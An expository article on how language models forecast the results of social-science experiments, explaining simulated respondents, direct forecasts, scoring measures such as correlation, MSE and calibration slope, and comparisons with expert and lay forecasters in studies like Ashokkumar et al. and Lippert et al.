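# Language models as forecasters of human behavioral experiments, and the limits of simulation

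## How experiments are forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast the results of experiments on people. Psychologists, economists and political scientists run such experiments to find out whether a message, a payment or a change of rules affects what people think or do. Recruiting participants takes time and money, so researchers leave many ideas untested. Good enough forecasts could help them choose which ideas to test and inform decisions that nobody has the means to study first.

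Researchers commonly use a language model to forecast an experiment in one of two ways. They can have the model answer the experiment's questions as one participant after another, then analyse the answers as if people had given them. Or they can give the model a description of the experiment and ask it to estimate the result. Forecasts from either method are easy to produce but rather hard to judge, because a forecast can be right about which of two messages works better and badly wrong about how much better.

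### An experiment and its effect

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) later put the same question to language models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. This section uses a modified version of the question as an example.

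Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults and a computer randomly assigns each of them to one of two versions of the story. The control group reads the original, and the treatment group reads it with an added sentence explaining that the store's supplier has raised its own price. Everyone then rates the fairness of the store's price increase from 0 to 100. The control group averages 30 and the treatment group 34. Because assignment was random, the groups differ systematically only in whether they read the added sentence, so the 4-point gap estimates that sentence's *treatment effect*. A treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that an intervention causes, compared with a control condition.

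Let Y(1) be the rating a person would give after reading the extra sentence and Y(0) the rating the same person would give without it. The treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone. Nobody can observe both ratings for one person, so the experiment has to compare groups.

Different experiments have outcomes in different units, such as points on a fairness scale or days of school attendance. To compare effects across experiments, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome, a measure of how widely individual values scatter around their average. If fairness ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 4-point effect is 4/25, or 0.16 *SD units*.

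The measured effect is also only an estimate. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, its standard error is about 1.6 points, and a second run of the same experiment could easily give 2 or 6 points. This sampling error alone will make any forecaster, human or machine, miss by some margin.

Many researchers file a *pre-registration* before they collect data. This is a public, dated plan that names the groups, the outcome and the analysis. It is useful for forecasting because it describes the experiment without the result and settles in advance which comparison counts. The model may still have seen the result elsewhere, so a forecast is a real test only if the result appeared after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its developer says the training data contain little or nothing. Otherwise the model may be repeating a finding from its training data, a problem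 known as contamination. Cutoffs can be imprecise. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, lists two for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a "reliable knowledge" cutoff of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025.

### Simulating the participants

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) divides a simulation prompt into three parts: a description of a person or group, the stimulus, and the questionnaire. For the shovel experiment, the description might be of a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who finished high school and votes Republican. The stimulus is one of the two versions of the story, and the questionnaire is the fairness question with its scale from 0 to 100. The model returns a number. A model prompted this way is a *simulated respondent*.

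The researcher repeats the prompt with many profiles, chosen to match the population of interest, then averages the ratings in each condition and subtracts one average from the other, as with any survey data. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) forecast American survey experiments this way in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, write the human treatment effect as τ<sub>H</sub> and the simulated one as τ<sub>L</sub>. The forecast is τ<sub>L</sub>, and it is judged by how close it comes to τ<sub>H</sub>.

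A researcher can also request a probability for every answer option, instead of one answer per profile, and average the probabilities. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares this method with counting single choices. Laboratory experiments often run over several rounds, so the prompt has to include what happened in earlier rounds. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of experiments in operations management, adapted the original participants' instructions and gave each simulated participant its own earlier questions and answers. Every new participant started with a blank record.

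The method took shape in 2023. Lisa Argyle and co-authors conditioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on thousands of backstories taken from real participants in American surveys. They called the procedure silicon sampling, and researchers still often call a set of simulated respondents a *silicon sample*. Horton, who also used GPT-3 in the first draft of his paper, argued that economists could use a language model much as they use the imaginary *Homo economicus*. They already give him resources and preferences and deduce what he would do; with a language model, they could simulate the behavior instead. In the current version of the shovel study, Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four price increases from six political outlooks, ranging from socialist to libertarian, and collected 100 answers for each combination. GPT-4 generally rated larger increases more harshly, but was more tolerant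 of them when given a right-leaning outlook.

The third paper of that year, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), moved from opinions to behavior. It proposed the *Turing experiment*, in which a machine imitates a whole sample of participants and the outcome is compared with that of a human study. Alan Turing's original test has the machine imitate only one person, well enough to fool a judge. Varying little more than the name in the prompt (such as Ms. Olson), Aher and colleagues reran four classic studies, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks. Aher and colleagues also stated that neither the procedure nor the training data should include results from the experiment being simulated, a condition that later work has struggled with. They conceded that this is difficult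 to enforce with models that others have trained, and wrote new variations for three of the four studies.

One advantage of simulation over a human experiment is that the same simulated respondent can read each version of the story with no memory of the other. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the effect for respondent i as τ<sub>i</sub> = g(1; x<sub>i</sub>) − g(0; x<sub>i</sub>), where x<sub>i</sub> is the respondent's profile and g is the model's answer with (1) or without (0) the treatment. This is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), which no one can observe in a person, though here it describes only the model.

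Because the method produces individual answers, the researcher can also, for example, compare young and old participants, calculate the share who give the lowest rating, or study what happens when participants talk to each other. Zhu and colleagues simulated groups of foreign-policy advisers, some of which decided as equals while others advised a leader who made the final decision.

The method has limits. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) notes that invented profiles support predictions only about a population; to predict individuals, the researcher must be able to match each profile to a real person. A large silicon sample also doesn't make a forecast certain. Ten thousand simulated answers are almost as easy to produce as one thousand, and the larger sample shrinks the standard error of the simulated effect. But that standard error measures how much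 the output varies from call to call, not how far the model's answers are from people's. Some treatments are also hard to simulate, because a prompt can contain a story about shovels but can hardly reproduce two years of schooling.

### Asking for the result

In a *direct forecast*, the model predicts a study's result without simulating its participants. In Vivalt's procedure, for example, the model receives the study's pre-registration or analysis plan and a question that specifies the intervention, the comparison group, the outcome and the unit. One question was about the effect of several pricing schemes, taken together, on the probability that a shop visitor would buy something, measured in percentage points. The model has no web search or other tools. It returns a mean and a set of quantiles, and it is instructed to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and the study's sampling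 error.

For the shovel experiment, the output might be a mean of 5 points, a 10th percentile of 1 and a 90th percentile of 9. This forecast gives an 80% probability that the measured effect will be between 1 and 9 points.

In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4.

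Direct forecasting can be applied to more experiments than simulation, since it can cover anything that a protocol can describe. Vivalt's sample includes a two-year school trial of an AI tutor and a study of savings and health in Kenya. Direct forecasts also include a stated uncertainty. However, each forecast gives only one estimate, so the researcher has to ask about each quantity separately and has no individual answers from which to calculate subgroup differences later. The quality of the description may also matter. Vivalt found that forecasts based on longer protocols tended to have smaller errors, although the pattern varied between models and may reflect differences between the studies.

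Simulating an experiment with a language model and asking the model to predict the result can give different answers. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton built simulations of a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction, then asked the model what effects the simulations would show. It predicted the directions of the effects correctly but not their sizes. The study compared these predictions with the simulations rather than with human experiments. It therefore shows that simulating provides information that asking does not, but it doesn't show whether that information is true of people.

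### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the shovel experiment has three treatment groups, each with a different extra sentence, and there is no sampling error. A model forecasts each effect at twice its true size.

| Sentence added to the story | True effect (points) | Forecast | Error | Forecast halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other stores in town charge the same | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The shovels have nearly sold out | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
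| The supplier has raised its price | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The most widely quoted score is the *correlation*, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and results fall along a straight line. Here r is 1. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the forecasts, so doubling them does not lower r, and neither would adding 10 points to each.

The *share of correct signs* is also perfect, since the forecast was that all three sentences would raise the rating, and all three did. This score is easy to understand but can easily be inflated. Researchers mostly test things they think will work, and Vivalt's sample contains few harmful effects, so a forecaster who always predicts a benefit will do well. Zhu and colleagues use both this score and a stricter version, in which they sort each effect into positive, negative or no clear signal and count a success only when the human and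 simulated results are in the same class.

*Mean squared error* (MSE) does penalize the doubling. It is the average of the squared errors, here (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is about 2.6 points in the original unit, which is a poor result for effects that average little more than 2 points. A forecaster who predicted zero for all three sentences would also have made errors of 1, 2 and 4, and would have had the same MSE. An MSE therefore means little without a benchmark such as "always predict zero".

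Halving the forecasts removes the error in this case. The factor of 0.5 is the *calibration slope*, which is the slope of the line that best fits the true effects as a function of the forecasts. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that differences between forecasts are too large. Vivalt reports slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for three recent models on results released from May 2026 onward, so their forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Researchers can only learn the slope from experiments whose results are already known, so to correct a new forecast they have to assume that the next experiment resembles those.

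Which score matters depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone choosing the best of the three sentences needs only the ranking, which the uncorrected forecasts give. Someone planning a sample size needs the magnitude, because the number of participants required to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If the forecast is 8 and the true effect is 4, a researcher who trusts the forecast will recruit a quarter of the people needed.

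Sampling error in real experiments makes every forecaster look worse, and two of the scores can be corrected for it. The *disattenuated correlation* divides r by the square root of the reliability of the measured effects. Reliability is the share of the variance in those effects that comes from true differences rather than noise. If measured effects have a variance of 10 squared points and sampling error accounts for 2.5 of it, the reliability is 0.75, and an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.70/0.87, or about 0.81. The corrected figure estimates how well the forecasts track the true effects. Like the plain correlation, it doesn't measure whether the forecasts are the right size, and in a small set of experiments the reliability is itself a rough estimate.

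To correct the MSE, Vivalt subtracts the squared standard error of the measured effect from each squared forecast error. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in that comparison, this lowers the MSE from 0.0236 to 0.0145 on the questions where a standard error was available. The root mean squared error falls from about 0.15 to 0.12 SD units, so a fair part of the apparent forecasting error came from imprecision in the measured effects.

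*Interval coverage* is the share of results that fall within the forecast range, when a forecast includes one. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of results. In Vivalt's data, these ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results for five models, and 65.3% for the oldest, GPT-5.1, whose ranges were too narrow. Coverage alone is not enough, since a forecaster can always raise it by giving very wide ranges. It helps to check that the wide ranges fall on the questions that turn out to be hard, which they generally did in Vivalt's data.

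### Four things a model might get right

All of these scores require first deciding what the model should predict. There are at least four possible targets, and predicting one well is weak evidence that the model can predict the others.

An *average answer* is the kind of figure an opinion poll reports, such as the control group's average rating of 30 for the price increase. The *spread of answers* is how individual ratings are distributed around that 30, and a model can get the average right but the spread wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a survey comparison for the Pew Research Center, found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Aher and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem when they asked for general-knowledge estimates. Most participants simulated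 by the newer models gave exactly correct figures for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminum.

Too little spread in simulated responses, or homogeneity, also inflates any effect expressed in standard deviations (SD). If simulated fairness ratings have an SD of 10 points and human ratings have an SD of 25, a correct 4-point effect becomes 0.4 SD instead of 0.16. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes the inflated effects in standard chatbots' simulations to this mechanism.

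*One person's answer* is even harder to predict. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the background and survey history of members of a long-running panel and tested them on the same people's later answers. The histories brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one, but predictions for individuals remained limited. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a similar failure in another test of *digital twins*, simulated respondents that researchers build from extensive data about one real person. Part of the difficulty is that the same person often answers the same question differently on different occasions, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes. This inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be.

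A *treatment effect* is the difference between two averages, so errors in the averages may or may not cancel. For this reason, Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that simulated responses and simulated effects should be treated as separate targets. In the shovel experiment, a simulation that puts the control group at 45 and the treatment group at 49 is off by 15 points on both averages but gets the 4-point effect exactly right. If a simulation instead puts both groups at 32, it comes within 2 points of each average but shows no effect.

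## How well people forecast experiments

Judging whether a language model forecasts experiments better than experts requires knowing how well the experts do. The most extensive evidence comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite forecasts of its results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), two economists who lead the platform, analysed its first 100 projects, posted from 2020 to 2024. They had 53,298 forecasts, along with results for 66 of the projects.

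On average, people expected larger treatment effects than the experiments found. The average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect, so the forecasts are useful but need scaling down. The overestimation may be somewhat worse than it appears in the 66 projects, if researchers who find small effects take longer to report their results.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that, across five studies, 640 professional behavioral scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. This is compatible with the previous finding, because forecasts can correlate well with the effects and still be too large to beat a forecast of zero, as the doubled forecasts in the shovel example were. Individual forecasts also contain noise that averaging reduces. A model can therefore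 beat individual experts without forecasting well, so comparisons between models and people should also include the rule "always predict zero".

Experts can also get the level of an outcome right and the effect wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many were returned. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets without money and 66% for wallets holding $94. The actual rates were 39% and 66%. The economists were right about the wallets with money, but they expected the money to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

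### Academics, specialists and laypeople

In the 2025 version of the 100-project study, academics were "slightly" more accurate than non-academics. The revised summary, which Vivalt presented in April 2026, drops "slightly" but keeps the other main findings, including the finding that expertise in a study's own field did not make forecasts more accurate.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers alternately press the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. The 18 versions of the task differed in essentially one paragraph, which might offer a bonus per 100 points, promise a donation to charity or compare the worker with others. The researchers showed 208 academics the average scores in three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15. The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual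 scores and missed them by 94 points on average, or about 5%. This was easier than most forecasting tasks because the academics could use the three known scores to judge roughly where the rest would fall.

The usual signs of expertise did not predict more accurate forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as either. Academics who had published on the topic of a particular treatment forecast its result no better than those who had not. The average individual error was 169 points, and the data rule out an improvement of more than 8 points from such experience.

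Laypeople forecast worse than academics or equally well, depending on the measure. Undergraduates, MBA students and online workers all had larger absolute errors than the academics. But when DellaVigna and Pope compared only how people ranked the treatments, the typical individual in each group did about equally well, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results. The online workers' average forecast even ranked the treatments better than the academics' did, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83. The online workers were worse at predicting the overall level of the scores. A quarter of them expected scores that were, on average, at least 200 points too low, but an error like that doesn't change the ranking. Academics may therefore be no more useful than laypeople to someone who only needs to pick the best treatment.

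Past accuracy is a better guide to how well someone will forecast than their academic title. In the key-pressing study, DellaVigna and Pope tested whether accuracy on one simple payment treatment predicted accuracy on the others. Non-experts whose forecasts for that treatment were 100 points closer were about 30 points closer on the other treatments, compared with 9 points for academics. Using such measures, the researchers could pick out a top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students whose errors were 15% smaller than the academics'. The 100-project study also found that people who forecast one study well tend to forecast others well. In a progress report under Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, David Bernard also found that experienced forecasters outperformed academics from the platform.

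The platform pays a panel of regular forecasters, and its members are more accurate than other users. Repeat forecasters in general are not more accurate, so practice alone doesn't explain the panel's success. Pay may not explain it either, since DellaVigna and Pope found that online workers offered up to $5 each for accuracy forecast no better than those offered a small chance of a larger prize.

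The evidence is mixed on whether confident forecasters are more accurate, so it seems unwise to give them more weight until their record supports it. On the platform, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributed to overconfident forecasters. In the key-pressing study, however, the PhD students, MBA students and online workers who were more confident tended to be more accurate.

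### Why an average beats most of its members

Suppose four economists and a language model forecast the effects of the three sentences in the shovel experiment.

| | Other stores charge the same | Nearly sold out | Supplier raised its price | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect (points) | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Economist A | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Economist B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Economist C | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 |
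| Economist D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Pooled forecast of the four | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Language model | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.33 |

The *pooled forecast*, the average of the four individual forecasts, is more accurate than three of them. Economists A, B and C each make one large error, but on different sentences, so averaging reduces the effect of each error.

For any one question, the average of the individual squared errors equals the squared error of the pooled forecast plus the variance of the forecasts around their own average. For the first sentence, the individual squared errors average (0 + 16 + 1 + 1)/4 = 4.5, the pooled forecast has a squared error of 1, and the variance of the forecasts is 3.5. A pooled forecast can therefore never have a larger squared error than its members have on average, and the difference grows as the members disagree more.

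A pooled forecast may not beat most individual forecasters on a given question. In the key-pressing study, 37% of academics came closer than the pooled forecast on a typical treatment. Over all 15 treatments together, only 4% did, because different people were usually closest on different treatments.

Most of the gain from averaging forecasts comes from the first few people. DellaVigna and Pope found an average error of 169 points for individual academics, 114 for averages of five, 99 for averages of twenty and 93 for all 208. If the errors had been independent and centred on zero, averages of five would have missed by about 169/√5, or 76 points, and the full group by about 12. The academics shared most of the remaining error, so adding more of them would not have removed it. Similarly, the pooled forecast in the table is 1 point too high for every sentence.

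To correct a shared tendency to expect too much, researchers must instead shrink the forecasts by a factor estimated from earlier studies. Multiplying the pooled forecasts in the table by 0.7, for example, gives 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5, and cuts the average error from 1.00 to 0.33. In their revision, DellaVigna and Vivalt both shrink the forecasts and give more weight to people who have been accurate before, and they show how researchers can use the resulting forecasts to design experiments with more statistical power.

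The table also shows why "the model beat the experts" is ambiguous. The model's average error of 1.33 points is smaller than the average economist's (1.50) but larger than that of the economists' average forecast (1.00). Compared with each economist individually, the model is more accurate than A, B and C but less accurate than D. All three comparisons are legitimate, but they are useful for different decisions. A small charity that would otherwise ask one adviser should care about the individual comparison, while a research agency that can survey twenty people should care about the pooled one. In the key-pressing study, a model with an average error of 120 points would have comfortably beaten the average academic but lost to the average forecast of five academics.

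### Betting on replications

A *prediction market* is another way to pool forecasts. Participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the final price serves as the group's probability that it will. Psychologists and economists have mostly used these markets to predict replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether the effect appears again.

*Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) reports that forecasts in the early projects of whether studies would replicate were right 58% to 86% of the time, with prediction markets averaging 73% and surveys 66%. Evans and colleagues found a similar gap, with forecasts correlating with replication outcomes at 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar,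 Viganola and colleagues (2026) concluded that markets can predict replications to some extent but are far from perfect, and that running the replication is much more informative.

People's accuracy at predicting replications is a weak benchmark for models that forecast new experiments, because someone predicting a replication already knows what the original study found and only has to say whether it will hold up. To keep forecasts independent, the Social Science Prediction Platform collects them separately instead of running a market, where traders can see one another's guesses.

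### What a fair contest requires

People and models should forecast the same questions. Visitors to the platform choose which surveys to take, so a model's error over all questions is not comparable with the error of people who answered only some. Often there are no human forecasts. Vivalt, for example, compares models' forecasts of economics trials with a forecast of zero and with the average effect in other papers, which shows that the models add information but not that they beat economists. The human forecasters for the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used were laypeople, so beating them does not show that a model can beat specialists.

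For a fair comparison, people and models also need the same information. The academics in the key-pressing study saw three actual results and could try the task themselves. A model without those results would have had to guess the general level of the scores, which the online workers got wrong. Models can also have more information than people. Vivalt's models received whole study protocols, while a typical survey on the platform takes 5 to 20 minutes. The answer format can also affect forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) randomly varied how people entered their forecasts and found that sliders with a wider range produced higher forecasts. Other changes of format made little difference.

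People need a reason to try, and the payment should reward honest forecasts. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation and punishment in groups, 53 academics did the same prediction task as 500 laypeople, half of whom had taken part in the experiment itself. The laypeople could earn up to $0.50 per prediction, while 47 of the academics were not paid directly for accuracy. The bonus went mainly to the most accurate tenth on each prediction, which can encourage people to gamble on extreme answers. DellaVigna and Pope avoided such a tournament for this reason. They drew five people at random and paid each $1,000 minus an amount proportional to their mean squared error, so the best strategy was to report the score one expected. A model should also be told the scoring rule, because the best answer is the mean under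 squared error and the median under absolute error.

Finally, the organisers should fix the pooling rule before they see any results. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, had 129 research teams submit methods for combining the forecasts of 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sports. The number of methods that beat the plain mean and median varied by subject, and the teams were overconfident about their own entries. Using past outcomes was the main feature that predicted success, and it helped only in politics and climate. Because many rules are plausible and there is little to separate them in advance, anyone who chooses one after seeing the results can easily find one that favours their side. The organisers should also decide on any shrinkage in advance. If they correct the model's forecasts for overestimation but not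 the human ones, part of the model's lead will come from the correction.

The pooling rule has to cover the model's runs as well. Twenty runs of one model are not equivalent to twenty people, because they share that model's errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that averaging works because forecasters' errors are partly independent. Different models are more likely to meet that condition than repeated runs of one model. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) offers some support from a related procedure, in which three different models became more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while copies of a single model did not. A fair contest would compare one run with one person, and a pool of models with a pool of people, and report the size of each pool.

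## Tests on completed survey experiments

The easiest way to test a language model as a forecaster is to withhold the results of completed experiments and see how well the model predicts them. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer did this in a 2026 *Nature* study of 70 American survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants and yielded 469 treatment effects. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate the participants.

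*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, describes an earlier version of this work. It also used 70 experiments, but counted 476 effects and 105,165 participants. Several of the most detailed figures come from the working paper, so they may differ slightly from the published ones.

### The archive and the prompts

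Most of the 70 experiments came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American program that runs researchers' survey experiments on nationally representative samples. The others came from an archive of replications. All 70 were preregistered. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so a collection of journal articles contains too few small effects and failures. An archive of preregistered experiments should contain more of them, which makes it a harder and fairer test.

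GPT-4 simulated the answers of many American adults in every condition, using profiles that together resembled the national population. The researchers also averaged over different wordings of the prompt, because rephrasing an instruction or reordering the profile can change a model's answer.

In the 2024 version, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, or 0.91 after adjusting for sampling error in the experiments. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.91 corresponds to about 83%, not the 91% that people sometimes cite.

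For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,659 laypeople. The laypeople's pooled forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the results, and averaging them with GPT-4's raised the correlation to 0.88. The published version describes the accuracy of the model and the pooled human forecasts as similar. Neither comparison includes experts, so the archive can't be used to test whether they would have been more accurate. DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing study suggests that academics might not have ranked the effects much better than laypeople but might well have estimated their sizes more accurately.

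The correlations also stayed high for studies that were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, and for several open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Open-weight models make the finding easier to check. Steve Bickley, of QUT's School of Economics and Finance in Australia, pointed out in a commentary on the study that a company can change or retire a proprietary model such as GPT-4 without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test.

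### Forecasts that were too large

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. In the 2024 version, its root mean squared error was larger than the laypeople's. It became smaller than theirs only after the researchers rescaled both sets of forecasts, multiplying GPT-4's by 0.56. The errors in this table are in percentage points of the response scale.

| | Correlation with results | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
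|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Laypeople | 0.79 | 8.4 | 6.0 |

Squaring these figures gives the mean squared error. Rescaling reduces it by roughly three-quarters for GPT-4, from about 119 to 28, and by half for laypeople, from about 71 to 36, because laypeople also exaggerated effects, but less. A researcher who planned an experiment around GPT-4's uncorrected forecasts would typically have recruited only about 31% of the participants needed (0.56 squared).

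The corrected error of 5.3 points would carry over to a new experiment only if the same correction factor applied. A reanalysis in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. In this archive, the simulated effect was larger than the human effect only 52.9% of the time, and the 95% interval, from 44.7% to 61.0%, includes an even split. Among effects where the model and the human participants agreed on the direction, the share was 57.5%.

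This is consistent with a correction factor of 0.56 if a minority of forecasts are far too large. Suppose three true effects are 2, 2 and 10 points and the forecasts are 1, 1 and 20. Only one forecast is too large, but the single multiplier that minimizes the squared error is about 0.51 because that forecast dominates the calculation. Applying the multiplier corrects the large forecast but makes the two small ones worse, since they were already too low. If GPT-4's errors follow this pattern, Bickley's summary that it estimated effects at about twice their real size is right on average but a poor guide to any particular forecast. Researchers would do better to estimate the correction separately for small and large forecasts, if they have enough past experiments.

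### Differences between groups

Ashokkumar and colleagues also compared GPT-4's forecasts with results for different groups within the population. GPT-4 did broadly well in each group, although Bickley notes that its accuracy was sometimes higher for white and Republican participants. But it was weak at forecasting how an effect would differ between groups.

A forecaster can predict a treatment's effect accurately within each group and still fail to predict how the effect differs between groups. Suppose the sentence about the supplier in the shovel experiment raises fairness ratings by 4 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, and a model forecasts 5 and 4. Each forecast is off by only one point, but the predicted difference between the parties has the wrong sign. Across many experiments, the model's forecasts could still correlate highly with the results in both groups, because a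 message that works well for Democrats usually works fairly well for Republicans too.

Imprecise human data may explain some of the weakness. If half of the participants belong to each group, the standard error of the difference between the two group effects is twice that of the overall effect. In the shovel experiment it would be about 3.2 points instead of 1.6, so a real difference of one point would be very hard to detect. Even perfect forecasts would correlate weakly with differences measured so imprecisely. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher should not rely on a simulation to decide which group will respond most to a message.

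### What a correlation across studies can hide

A correlation of 0.85 over 70 experiments doesn't show that a forecaster can tell good interventions from bad ones. A forecaster could put the three treatments in each of two experiments in exactly the wrong order and still achieve a high correlation across all six treatments.

| Experiment | Treatment | True effect (points) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
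| First | A | 1 | 3 |
| First | B | 2 | 2 |
| First | C | 3 | 1 |
| Second | D | 11 | 13 |
| Second | E | 12 | 12 |
| Second | F | 13 | 11 |

The correlation is −1 within each experiment but about 0.95 over all six treatments, because nearly all of the variation lies between the experiments. The squared distances of the six true effects from their overall mean of 7 add up to 154, of which 150 comes from the gap between the two experiments and 4 from differences within them. The forecaster predicts the gap correctly but reverses the differences within each experiment, so the overall correlation is (150 − 4)/154.

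A foundation using this forecaster to choose between the two lines of research would correctly fund the second. But a researcher using it to find the best of the second experiment's three treatments would pick D, the worst. Most proposals to screen interventions with language models involve the researcher's kind of choice, between alternatives aimed at the same outcome, so correlations within experiments are the more relevant evidence.

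The direction of each comparison can also inflate a correlation. Many survey experiments have no natural control group. If half the participants read about a male candidate and half about a female one, the researcher can subtract either average from the other, and the sign of the effect depends on that choice. Suppose three true effects are 4, 5 and 6 and the forecasts are 6, 5 and 4, which gives a correlation of −1. If the researcher reverses the subtraction in the third experiment, the effects become 4, 5 and −6 and the forecasts 6, 5 and −4. The correlation is now about 0.99, mostly because the forecaster got the directions right. That is useful, but the forecasts still rank the sizes of the effects in reverse order.

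These examples show only that GPT-4's correlation could have arisen this way. There is some indirect evidence that variation between experiments raised the correlation. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations on megastudies (large experiments that each test many interventions against the same outcome) than on the 70 survey experiments. Megastudies differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

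### One experiment and 119 researchers

Lippert and colleagues provide the comparison with experts that the larger archive lacks, but only for one project. The project tested an earlier finding that people see angry men as competent and high in status but penalize women for the same anger. Independent research teams built 27 versions of the experiment, using videos, audio recordings, written stories and a graphic novel. Each version showed a man or a woman responding to an incident at work, with or without anger. In total, 7,665 people in 23 countries rated that person on six characteristics, including warmth, dominance and competence.

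The team measured anger's effect on each of the six ratings separately for male and female targets and for male and female participants, which gave 24 effects. GPT-4 forecast these effects directly, receiving all 24 questions in one prompt and returning 24 numbers. The team ran the prompt 50 times and averaged the answers. The 119 researchers had forecast the same effects in a survey that paid for accuracy.

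| | Typical correlation, one forecaster or run | Typical squared error, one forecaster or run | Correlation of the average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Students, first group | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Students, second group | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The typical figures are medians, and the squared errors are in squared SD units. With 24 effects, the difference between 0.89 and 0.87 is far too small to matter, since the confidence intervals largely overlap (0.76 to 0.95 for GPT-4 and 0.71 to 0.94 for the researchers). A single run of GPT-4 ranked the effects better than a typical researcher and estimated their sizes about as accurately. GPT-4 was also more reliable, with a squared error of 0.39 in its worst run, compared with 3.33 for the worst researcher.

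The table shows the forecasts that the students, members of a university subject pool in Auckland, made before receiving any help. Individually they did poorly, but the average forecast of one group had a correlation of 0.92, higher than both GPT-4's and the researchers'. However, its squared error was more than four times GPT-4's. Apparently, achieving a correlation of about 0.9 on this task required neither expertise nor a language model, and predicting the effect sizes accurately was harder.

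The high correlations have the same cause as in the example with two experiments. Lippert and colleagues explain that they came largely from differences between the six characteristics. Anyone who expects an angry person to seem more dominant and less warm will do well on that measure. The project's actual question was whether anger harms women more than men. The researchers had expected more bias, but gender made little difference. Whether a forecaster anticipated this barely affects the correlation across all 24 effects.

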